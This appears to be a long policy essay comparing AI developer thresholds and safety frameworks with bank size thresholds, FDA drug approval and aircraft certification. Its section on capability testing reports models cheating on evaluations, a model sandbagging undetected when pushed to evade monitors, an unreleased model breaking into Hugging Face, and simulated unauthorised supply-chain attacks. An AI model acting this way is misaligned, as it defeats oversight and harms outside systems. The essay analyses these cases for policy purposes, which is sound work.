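Research spending has one large advantage over a count of operations, which is that it does not fall just because a company learns to train a model more cheaply. The company usually spends the savings on more experiments and further models. A rule based on spending would also cover everything the company builds, including models it never releases, and a developer could not escape it by trimming a training run. The Carnegie proposal to base coverage on the company rests on a similar idea.

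Revenue is a poorer guide to danger, because a developer can build a dangerous model before it has customers. The Kill Switch Act shows the problem. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and the breach involved an unreleased model. Any revenue test would likewise exempt a well-funded laboratory with no product. Revenue is better suited to deciding which developers can afford an annual audit.

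Spending thresholds have their own difficulties. Someone must decide which costs count as AI research, and a company could move some of them to a partner or a foreign affiliate. A threshold could also cover a retailer that spends a billion dollars on software to recommend shoes. DeepSeek's R1 reportedly cost $6 million, although CSIS notes that all the computing behind it seems to have cost far more. Michigan lawmakers have tried to account for this difference by covering a model that cost over $5 million if its developer has spent over $100 million on computing for models in the past year.

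The FRONTIER Act's tiers share the weakness of the computing threshold because they apply only to companies that have already crossed it. A developer could spend $20 billion on AI and have no obligations under the tiers if every model it trained stayed below 10^26. Anthropic's federal proposal has the same structure, though its lower threshold would cover more models. A better rule would cover companies with either a large training run or very high research spending, and let the regulator exempt those such as the shoe retailer.

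### The $50 billion line for banks

American bank regulators had already tried a size threshold. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Federal Reserve to apply stricter standards to bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. These included stress tests (calculations of whether a bank would survive a severe recession), larger holdings of cash and easily sold assets, and plans for winding the bank up if it failed. The reasons for using size were much the same as in AI. A bank's assets appear in its accounts every quarter, the failure of a big bank usually does more damage, and small banks avoid the expense.

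Some banks limited their growth to stay below the thresholds. New York Community Bancorp kept its balance sheet just under $50 billion for several years, and passed that figure in 2018 after Congress had raised the threshold. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2023) estimated the cost of the rules across the industry from the unusual number of banks just below the Dodd-Frank thresholds. It assumed that a bank will give up profitable growth only if crossing the threshold would cost it more. The estimated costs were substantial, but much lower than the banks' own estimates. Legislators might expect AI companies to exaggerate the cost of a threshold in a similar way.

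A bank that stays below a size threshold is smaller than it would otherwise have been, which serves part of the rule's purpose. But an AI developer that stays below 10^26 operations by training more efficiently may produce an equally capable model.

In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which stricter rules automatically apply to banks from $50 billion to $250 billion. Supporters argued that regional banks with ordinary business did not threaten the financial system and should not face rules designed for Wall Street. The Federal Reserve kept the power to apply stricter standards to banks between $100 billion and $250 billion, and in 2019 it chose fairly light ones for most of them.

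### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank was one beneficiary. Its chief executive, Greg Becker, had asked Congress in 2015 for a higher threshold. Its parent company had about $51 billion in assets at the end of 2017, so it was just reaching the old threshold when Congress raised it. It then grew from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion at the end of 2021. The stricter rules for banks above $100 billion applied only after a delay, and Silicon Valley Bank's first Federal Reserve stress test was not due until 2024.

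Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10, 2023. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Most of its deposits came from technology companies and their investors, and most were above the $250,000 federal insurance limit, so depositors had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. They withdrew about $42 billion in one day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next morning.

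The Federal Reserve published its *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* that April, under its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr. The review blamed the bank's managers first, for failing to control basic risks. It also found that supervisors had been slow to understand how vulnerable the bank was and too slow to make it fix the problems they did find. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The review concluded that the looser rules of 2019 and a policy change that made supervisors less assertive had weakened oversight. It estimated that the earlier rules would have required the bank to hold more liquid assets than it did.

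People still disagree about whether the change caused the failure. Bill Nelson of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, argued soon afterwards that the bank would have passed the full liquidity test. That test also covers a month of withdrawals, and no ordinary reserve of liquid assets would have met demands for $142 billion in two days. Earlier stress tests might not have helped either, since the Federal Reserve's main scenarios in those years combined a recession with low interest rates, whereas high rates caused this bank's trouble. Randal Quarles, Barr's predecessor, has rejected the review's criticism of the loosening. Neither he nor Barr is neutral, since Quarles led the loosening and Barr had helped design the Dodd-Frank Act at the Treasury.

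The 31 findings are the best evidence against putting most of the blame on the threshold. Supervisors already had the authority to act on what they knew, but they hesitated, much as the FAA did before the TWA crash. Still, a bank that had faced tougher standards from 2018 might have corrected its management of interest-rate risk while it was a third of the size. The higher threshold probably made the failure more likely, but nobody can show that the old one would have prevented it. The 2018 act also allowed the Federal Reserve to be stricter with a bank of this size, so the regulator is partly responsible.

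The bank's growth is the most relevant part of its history for AI. The bank tripled in size in two years, faster than the rules for larger banks could take effect. The state AI laws have a similar delay, because a developer becomes "large" only if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company that passed that figure in February would not need a safety framework until the following January, even if it released several frontier models in between. Total assets also do not measure the bank's main weaknesses, which were its uninsured depositors and its long-term bonds.

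The two kinds of threshold go out of date in opposite directions, however. Inflation and economic growth make a $50 billion bank less important every year, so there is a reasonable case for raising the bank threshold from time to time. Better methods make each year's models more capable for the same 10^26 operations, so the AI threshold may need to be lowered. A power only to raise the threshold, as in the FRONTIER Act summary, would therefore suit a bank regulator better than an AI regulator.

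## Capability thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks

The state laws leave each company to decide which abilities are too dangerous to release without safeguards. Under the companies' safety frameworks, if tests show that a model has a given dangerous ability, the company must have stated safeguards in place before releasing the model or, for the most dangerous abilities, before developing it further. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

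People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on rules that take effect when a model reaches a capability threshold. Someone who doubts that a model will ever help a novice build a weapon loses little by promising to act if one does. But the promise's value depends on how reliably the test detects that capability, and the company that made the promise can usually change it.

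### The current thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each capability it tracks. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These figures are far higher than the 50 casualties or $1 billion in the state laws. The table compares this framework with versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

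| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dangers covered | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, AI that improves itself | Biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by the model, automated research | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, manipulation, automated AI research, models that undermine human control |
| Example of a threshold | The model gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon | The model gives someone with basic technical training significant help in making a known weapon | The model helps people with modest resources to cause harm on a severe scale |
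| What follows | Safeguards before release; at Critical, during development too | Safeguards, and regular public reports on the remaining risk | A safety case, or written argument that the risk is acceptable, which a company body must approve before release |

### From a test to a decision

OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons shows how a test result leads to a decision. Nobody can safely test whether a novice could build a weapon with a model's help, so OpenAI tests the model for skills that a novice would probably lack, mainly troubleshooting failed laboratory procedures. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the results of four such tests on a model that OpenAI released on September 3, 2026. Each test had a pass mark based on human experts' performance.

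Astra scored above the mark on three of four tests, once OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers on one of them. It scored 56% on virology problems, against a mark of 31%, and 48% on errors in unpublished laboratory procedures, against a mark of 36%. On published procedures it scored 41%, below the mark of 54%. On the test of hands-on knowledge, it refused to answer many of the questions and scored 63%, below the mark of 80%. OpenAI then counted the refusals as correct, because a model that refuses may still know the answer, and the score rose to 90%.

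Under the framework, the results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, which may weigh other evidence and does not have to follow the scores. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution, while noting that studies of people working in real laboratories might change that conclusion. The advisory group then reviews a second report, on whether the safeguards are good enough, and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

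Astra scored below the marks on all four tests for the Critical level in biology. These marks are less certain. OpenAI acknowledged that setting them was difficult for three of the tests, and relied partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

### What a capability test can show

A model that succeeds at a dangerous task has the ability, provided it really did the task. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but in one case it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built a new test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so memory could not explain all of its success.

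Models also cheat, for instance by finding the answers in the test's own files. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, according to its list of publications. Cheating can make a result almost meaningless. METR (2026) estimated the length of tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a person. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

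A model's failure on a test is harder to interpret, because the testers may have given it too little time, poor tools or a badly worded instruction, and someone more determined might get better results from it. OpenAI's framework therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. AISI has found that giving models more computation during a test changes their measured ability.

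The model may also deliberately underperform on tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this undetected when testers pushed it to evade its monitors. OpenAI prompted this behaviour, so it is not evidence that Astra hid any ability in the tests that set its ratings. But the framework's remedy for deliberate underperformance is to use better testing methods or assume a higher score, and testers may not know they need it if they cannot detect the problem.

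Testing what a model tends to do is harder still. OpenAI built simulations that tempted a model to attack the systems around a task instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Later that month, the UK institute reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results may be correct, since the simulations differed, but a company that had seen only the first would have been too confident.

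### How OpenAI handled the Critical rating

Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cyberattack. A model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

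OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out this level. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet new security controls and began monitoring all of the model's tool use. It had already paused some training for two weeks because another of its models had broken into Hugging Face in July. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) added on August 18 that OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold. These precautions were expensive, since the monitoring used about a fifth as much computing as the work it monitored.

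OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. On September 1, the company confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. The model went on sale two days later, with its most advanced cyber abilities limited at first to a small group of testers.

The evidence for the rating was strong but mixed. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a widely used browser and an operating system, and it broke into both without their guidance. After 29 hours, its first attack on the browser worked only on a version that lacked some of the usual protections. Twelve hours later, it had succeeded against the official release. The security firm Irregular also tested the model and saw large gains, but no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, neither Astra nor its predecessor solved any challenge in the hardest category.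 It is also a matter of judgement whether a browser and an operating system amount to "many" critical systems. Given that doubt, OpenAI chose the stricter rating, although this delayed its own product.

It is less clear that OpenAI followed its rule about what to do next. The framework requires the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 version contained no such standard, and OpenAI wrote there that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. It announced a revision only on August 18, after the warning about Astra, and then rated Astra under the existing thresholds.

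Between August 7 and September 1, OpenAI thought that Astra might be Critical and continued the work that met its new controls. By the time it formally rated the model Critical, it had also decided that the safeguards were adequate, so the duty to halt never plainly applied. OpenAI can fairly reply that it acted before it was certain, and that the rule requires it to specify safeguards, which it did. But it published only a summary of its safeguards report, so outsiders cannot judge whether the safeguards would meet a reasonable Critical standard. A better rule would specify what the company must do while it cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold, since careful testers will often be in that position.

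### The British test

Three months after the release, the UK institute published results for GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. It had spent five months building a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The models were given a goal and no hints. GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A run typically cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. The Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that the institute thinks the way the two Astra models worked supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both.

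The test conditions favoured the models, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains. A setup error gave them more initial access than the institute intended, some standard protections were off, and no security staff were watching. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

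The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards, which makes sense for measuring ability. The results therefore support the rating, but they don't show whether OpenAI was right to release the models, because that decision depended on how well the safeguards work.

There is some sign that OpenAI's internal checks can stop a release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

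### What the companies have changed

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous ability in its April 2025 revision of the Preparedness Framework. The first version had set a Critical threshold for a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that much of the problem needed society-wide solutions. It moved persuasion to its ordinary usage policies. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this reasoning unconvincing because a problem that needs a response from society may also need one from the company.

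Google DeepMind instead added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months later. OpenAI, which had dropped manipulation from its own framework, covered it again in May 2026 in a separate document written to meet its obligations in California and under the EU's Code of Practice (OpenAI, 2026). The new document need not use the old threshold.

The 2025 revision also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the risk to everyone and limit what its own safeguards could achieve. It must first confirm that the release has happened, announce the change publicly, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions may soon matter because the National Cyber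 Security Centre expects freely downloadable models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, and nobody can keep safeguards on a model that anyone can download and alter.

Anthropic has made the largest retreat from a stated commitment. Its 2023 policy promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In May 2025, days before first applying its stricter "ASL-3" security standard to a model, the company narrowed the standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders stealing the weights. In February 2026, it dropped its general promise to pause unilaterally. It argued that tests often gave ambiguous results, that one company could not achieve the strictest safeguards alone, and that if only careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. It replaced the promise with regular public risk reports and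 a published safety plan.

Anthropic says its commitment to scaling safely has not changed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had swapped their usual roles that August, according to the article, with OpenAI slowing down.

### Learning or retreat

Critics point out that no outside standard prevented any of these changes, and even the state laws let a company weaken its framework if it publishes its reasons. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the 2025 version, found it clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together but concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment", because it does not say how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works.

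The companies reply, with a good deal of truth, that they wrote the first thresholds before anyone knew how to measure these abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's framework dates from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. Even specialist testers have misjudged the pace of progress. The UK institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its simulated network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A company that could never revise its framework would still be using tests that every new model passes.

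Learning and better measurement explain some changes to the frameworks much better than others. OpenAI has retired tests that stopped distinguishing between models, and in 2025 it removed its "low" and "medium" ratings because they had no practical effect. Both changes look like learning. Better measurement doesn't explain why a company would allow itself weaker safeguards when a rival behaves badly, or drop a promise to pause because others would not pause too. The arguments for those changes are about competition, and they may be right, but they were already available in 2023, when the companies made the promises.

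The timing of a change can also suggest the reason for it. A company gains little immediately by relaxing a rule long before it affects any of the company's models. When a company relaxes a rule days before it would apply, as Anthropic did with its rule on insiders, the most likely explanation is that the company could not comply in time or thought compliance too burdensome. It may still have been right that the old rule was excessive, but it would need to show why.

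The most useful evidence would be a comparison, published with each revision, of what the old and new rules require for the models the company is now developing. An outside evaluator with access to those models could check it. If the old rule would have delayed a model and the new one does not, the company should have to justify the difference by showing what it has learned about the danger or the safeguards.

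## Drug approval in the United States

OpenAI decided for itself that its safeguards were good enough to release GPT-6 Astra. An American drug company, by contrast, can't sell a new drug until it convinces a government agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), that the drug is safe and that it works. Economists have studied this rule for more than fifty years and still disagree about whether its strictest parts have done more good than harm.

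### Sulfanilamide and thalidomide

In 1937 a Tennessee company began selling sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in a liquid form that would appeal to children. The solvent was a poison chemically related to antifreeze. The company had not tested the mixture for safety, and no law required it to. More than 100 people died. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) explains that the FDA had legal grounds to seize the remaining bottles only because the label said "elixir", which falsely implied that the liquid contained alcohol. In June 1938 Congress passed a drug bill that had been stalled for five years, and companies then had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

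Under the 1938 act, an application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative soon sold in more than 40 countries. FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* describes how Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer, refused to approve it because the evidence was thin, despite heavy pressure from the company. By the autumn of 1961, health officials abroad had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, which eventually affected thousands of babies.

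The old law had kept thalidomide off the American market, but it barely regulated testing. Seidman's 1977 article *The Politics of Policy Analysis* reports that 1,200 American doctors had received over 2.5 million "experimental" tablets. About 20,000 patients took them, at least 624 of whom were pregnant, and doctors had no legal duty to tell them the drug was experimental. The FDA found 17 cases of related birth defects in the United States.

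Congress responded in 1962 with amendments that gave the FDA control over human trials and, with some exceptions, required patients' consent. Companies also had to report harms that appeared after a drug went on sale. A new drug now stayed off the market if the FDA did nothing. The amendments also required companies to prove, with well-controlled studies, that a new drug worked. This requirement came from Senator Estes Kefauver's earlier hearings on drug companies, where witnesses said the companies charged high prices for new drugs of doubtful value. It had little to do with thalidomide, which did work as a sedative.

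### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A new drug now goes through these steps, which FDA's *The Drug Development Process* outlines:

1. The company tests the drug in the laboratory and on animals. It sends the FDA the results and a plan for human trials, which may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects.
2. In phase 1, about 20 to 100 people take the drug, mainly so that researchers can find a safe dose.
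3. In phase 2, up to several hundred patients take it, and researchers look for side effects and early signs that it works.
4. In phase 3, researchers compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment, usually at random, in roughly 300 to 3,000 patients.
5. The FDA reviews the evidence and decides whether to approve the drug for a stated use.
6. After approval, the company and the FDA watch for harms in ordinary use.

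The company needs permission twice, once before testing the drug on people and again before selling it. The average drug takes about eight and a half years from the laboratory to approval, according to Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy group. The paperwork grew along with the requirements. Seidman cites a drug company that submitted 27 pages for one product in 1938 and about 72,000 for another in 1968.

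### Two kinds of error

The FDA can err by approving a drug that does more harm than good, or by delaying or rejecting one that would have helped. Either mistake can kill people, but only the first leaves identifiable victims. When a drug injures someone, doctors can often trace the injury to the drug, and the patient can sue or testify. When a good drug arrives two years late, the people it would have saved die of their disease, as patients did before the drug existed, and their families may never learn that a drug awaiting approval could have saved them.

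Officials therefore have more to fear from approving a bad drug than from delaying a good one. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, said that Congress had held too many hearings on drug approvals to count, but that the agency could not find one on a failure to approve a drug. Companies, however, press for faster approval because they lose sales for every month of delay. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader told a Senate hearing that industry's influence on the FDA was a thousand times greater than that of consumer groups.

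It can also be hard to tell which mistake the agency has made. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman told a Senate subcommittee about two heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol, that were available in Britain but not in the United States. Within a few years British doctors found that practolol could seriously damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use. The delay had protected Americans from it. But Seidman also found that the FDA approved no new heart or circulation drugs between 1968 and 1972. FDA staff blamed a single official who distrusted the companies and thought there were enough drugs already, which is hard to defend as a careful weighing of risks.

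### What the 1962 law cost

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to measure the losses that nobody could see. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year as drugs between 1951 and 1962, but only 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the new law, he fitted an equation to the years 1948 to 1962:

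new drugs in a year = *a* + *b* × prescriptions + *c* × spending on doctors − *k* × new drugs introduced so far

The first two quantities (in logarithms, from about two years earlier) stand for the market size companies expected. The last reflects the idea that companies introduce fewer drugs when they already have most of the ones they want. With figures from after 1962, the equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year, and Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall of 25 a year to the amendments.

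Fewer new drugs might still have been a good result if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if advertising had fooled doctors before 1962, experience would have led them to stop prescribing the bad drugs. But new drugs from before 1962 had about the same market share four years after their introduction as after one. He concluded that doctors had wasted little on drugs that didn't work, and that the law had reduced good and bad drugs alike, much as an arbitrary quota would have. He put the lost value of the missing drugs at $300 million to $400 million a year, and added $50 million for weaker price competition. Even on assumptions that favoured the law, the waste it prevented was worth far less. The net cost was like a tax of 5% to 10% on Americans' spending on prescription drugs.

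His critics had a good objection to the first step, which assumes that nothing else important changed in 1962. Thalidomide itself had made companies and doctors more cautious, and one economist argued that the number of new drugs would have fallen even if the FDA had done nothing. Companies may also have used up the easier discoveries. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas tried to separate these causes by comparing the United States with Britain, where drug regulation remained looser until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell about threefold in Britain and sixfold in the United States. If the causes of the British decline had the same effect in the United States, the 1962 law accounts for the remaining halving. Their main statistical model gave a similar result, with the law multiplying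 the cost of a new drug by about 2.3.

The comparison probably understates the law's effect, because British companies also developed drugs for the American market. Grabowski and colleagues therefore weaken Peltzman's claim that the law explains the whole decline in new drugs, but support his view that it greatly reduced their number.

His estimate of the benefits is much less secure. The 1962 law also required the FDA to check whether the drugs it had approved since 1938 worked, and the FDA reports that about a third did not. Peltzman looked at the American Medical Association's evaluations of 80 new compounds from 1960 to 1962, and counted only eight as ineffective or unproven and another eight as no better than something cheaper. He left out mixtures of older drugs, which the FDA's review included and the association also criticised heavily, and this may partly explain the gap.

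Steady sales over four years are also weak evidence that the drugs worked, because they show only that doctors were satisfied. Doctors don't pay for the drugs they prescribe, and without a controlled trial they learn little about them from experience, since many patients get better anyway. A doctor whose patients recover after taking a useless pill will keep prescribing it.

There is even less evidence on safety. An article from the Cato Institute (2024), a think tank that generally opposes regulation, says its writers know of no published study showing that drugs are safer now than in the thalidomide era. The rules' effect is hard to isolate because the whole country adopted them at once and medicine changed in many other ways, so the lack of a study doesn't show that they failed.

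### Faster reviews and their deadlines

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, under a law that expires every five years unless Congress renews it. In return, the agency accepted target dates. By 2008 it was supposed to decide on 90% of applications within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* says the average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

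In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) used drug sales, review times and withdrawals to estimate the value of the faster reviews. They put the gain to patients and companies at $14 billion to $31 billion, which they described as equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. The two ranges imply that the researchers converted money into years of life at $100,000 a year; they did not count the years by following patients. They also estimated a loss of at most 56,000 years of life from drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. They called this an extreme upper bound because they attributed every withdrawal to the faster reviews and assumed that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody.

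The deadlines may themselves have caused safety problems. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that the FDA approved many drugs shortly before their deadlines. According to Relias Media's *News Briefs*, drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were later withdrawn or given serious safety warnings at four to five times the rate of drugs approved earlier or after the deadline. Reviewers may have hurried to finish, or they may have made the easy decisions early and left the doubtful drugs for the end. The drugs that missed their deadlines are some evidence against the second explanation, since they were presumably doubtful too but caused fewer problems.

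FDA staff replied in the journal that the data contained errors and that they could not reproduce the result with the agency's own records. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected the data and said the pattern remained. He and other colleagues found it again in a larger study in 2012. The effect is probably real, but nobody assigned deadlines at random, so its size is uncertain. It is also compatible with Philipson's result, because deadlines can lead to some bad approvals and still save lives on balance.

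### Harms that appear after approval

Even an unhurried review can't find a harm that the trials were too small to detect. Suppose a drug kills one patient in 10,000. If 3,000 people take it in a trial, the chance that it kills none of them is (1 − 1/10,000)^3,000, or about 74%. About 30,000 people would have to take it for a 95% chance of at least one such death. Trials of that size would cost far more and delay every drug, so the FDA accepts that some harms will emerge only when many people take a drug.

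The best-known example is the painkiller Vioxx, which the FDA approved in May 1999 after a six-month review. About 20 million Americans took it. Its maker, Merck, withdrew it in September 2004 because a trial of about 2,600 people had found roughly twice as many heart attacks and strokes among those taking Vioxx as among those taking a placebo. The trial was meant to test whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor who saw one had little reason to suspect the painkiller. Settling whether Vioxx raised the risk took a comparison with similar people who were not taking it, which wide use alone had not provided.

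David Graham, an FDA safety officer, and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If only a fifth of the lower number died, and each lost ten years of life, the total would be 176,000 years, more than three times the upper bound in Philipson and colleagues. Their bound relied on voluntary reports of harm from doctors and patients, which miss most cases of this kind.

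However, faster review may not have caused all of those deaths. A trial already under way when the FDA approved Vioxx showed in 2000 that patients taking it had several times as many heart attacks as patients taking an older painkiller. A review lasting 33 months, the 1991 average, would not have finished by then. But after seeing that result, the FDA left Vioxx on sale and added a warning to the label in 2002, so it might have approved the drug even after a longer review.

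The FDA sometimes knowingly approves a drug before the evidence is complete. In the late 1980s, people with AIDS protested that they were dying while the agency reviewed drugs, which drew attention to the victims of delay, who usually go unnoticed. Since 1992, the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases. A company can sell a drug if the drug improves a measure that probably predicts a real benefit, such as tumour size, but the company must then run a trial to confirm that patients live longer or feel better.

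Once a drug is on sale, the company has less reason to finish the confirmatory trial quickly. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department found that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals had incomplete confirmatory trials, and that about a third of those were past their planned completion dates. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. The confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. Congress now lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

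Makena's case was resolved quickly compared with those of some older drugs. According to the FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*, the agency's review of drugs approved before 1962 produced a final decision on a group of hormone tablets as recently as May 2026, and a few cases are still open. The drugs in the open cases may stay on sale in the meantime. Delay costs a company money before approval, which gives it a strong reason to produce the evidence, but once a drug is approved, the company can keep earning money from it while the question stays open.

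### Approval for AI models

Trials work well for drugs because the pill in the pharmacy is the same as the pill in the trial, and researchers can measure its effect on a specific disease. A frontier model has no single purpose to test. Its developer may update it after release, and customers connect it to new tools and data. The FDA faces a milder version of this problem because doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other diseases, but a drug has far fewer possible uses than a general-purpose model.

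Drug harms also usually affect patients one at a time, so a trial can estimate how often they occur. The catastrophes that the state AI laws cover might each happen only once, when one determined person out of millions of users finds a way to misuse a model. Watching a few thousand ordinary users would reveal almost nothing about that risk, so testers must look for the worst the model can do. Unlike a drug, a model may also conceal its abilities during testing. When OpenAI's testers pushed GPT-6 Astra to underperform on tests, it was able to do so without detection.

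An AI model can also do damage before anyone sells it, as OpenAI's unreleased model did at Hugging Face. A check at the point of sale would have come too late. Most of the Americans who took thalidomide also got it before any approval, and Congress responded by adding a check before human trials. The equivalent for AI would be a review before a developer gives a new model access to the internet or to the developer's internal systems. The state laws require only periodic summaries of the risks from internal use.

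A ten-month review would often be too slow for AI, because the developer would have moved on to a newer model before it ended. OpenAI, for example, had a successor to GPT-6 Astra within three months of releasing it. Delay also does harm in AI, for instance to hospitals that could have used a better model to find flaws in their software before criminals did. But people who take a risky drug usually hope to benefit from it, whereas the victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model. That justifies more caution about catastrophic risks than the FDA shows towards a cancer drug. Some bills in Congress would let an agency hold back a model, though few people propose anything as slow as drug approval.

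AI rules may do better to copy the parts of the system that avoid a single yes-or-no decision. William Wardell, a pharmacologist who documented how many drugs reached Britain before the United States, argued in the 1970s for releasing more drugs under close monitoring, with controls on how doctors used them. Thalidomide is now sold on roughly those terms. An FDA lawyer told Seidman that it would be on the market if it cured leukaemia, and the agency did approve it in 1998 for a complication of leprosy and in 2006 for multiple myeloma, another blood cancer. Only registered doctors and pharmacies can supply it, and women who could become pregnant must take regular pregnancy tests. Revlimid, a closely related drug sold under similar restrictions, was the second-best-selling drug in the country in 2019, according to the Cato Institute.

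Clinical trials are a kind of staged release, growing from a few dozen people to a few thousand. OpenAI did something similar when it first limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. A regulator could require such stages, and let a developer move from vetted testers to a limited set of customers and then to everyone only if each stage went well. The regulator wouldn't have to judge every possible use in advance, but it would have to look for harm actively, because the extra cyberattacks caused by one model would be as hard to pick out from the usual number as the extra heart attacks caused by Vioxx were.

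The late trials under accelerated approval suggest that a developer that releases a model before testing is complete should already have started the remaining tests, and should lose permission to expand access if they are late. Withdrawal could be much quicker than it was for Makena, since a company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off within hours. The company can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded its weights, so staged access has to come before it publishes them.

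## The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA approves aircraft but lets manufacturers' employees make many of the decisions on its behalf, whereas the FDA's own staff decide whether a new drug may go on sale. Airline flying became very safe under the FAA's arrangement. The agency also used it to approve the Boeing 737 MAX, and two of those aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

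### Type certification and delegation

Before airlines can fly a new model, its manufacturer needs a type certificate, the FAA's approval of the design. The company and the FAA agree on which rules apply, and the company files plans for showing that the design meets them. It then does the analyses and tests, and someone must formally find that each result shows compliance. Each aircraft built to the design also needs its own airworthiness certificate.

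US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified private people. Since 2009, Boeing has been able to choose employees, known as authorised representatives, to make findings on the FAA's behalf. Boeing pays them, and an FAA office decides which findings to delegate and supervises the arrangement.

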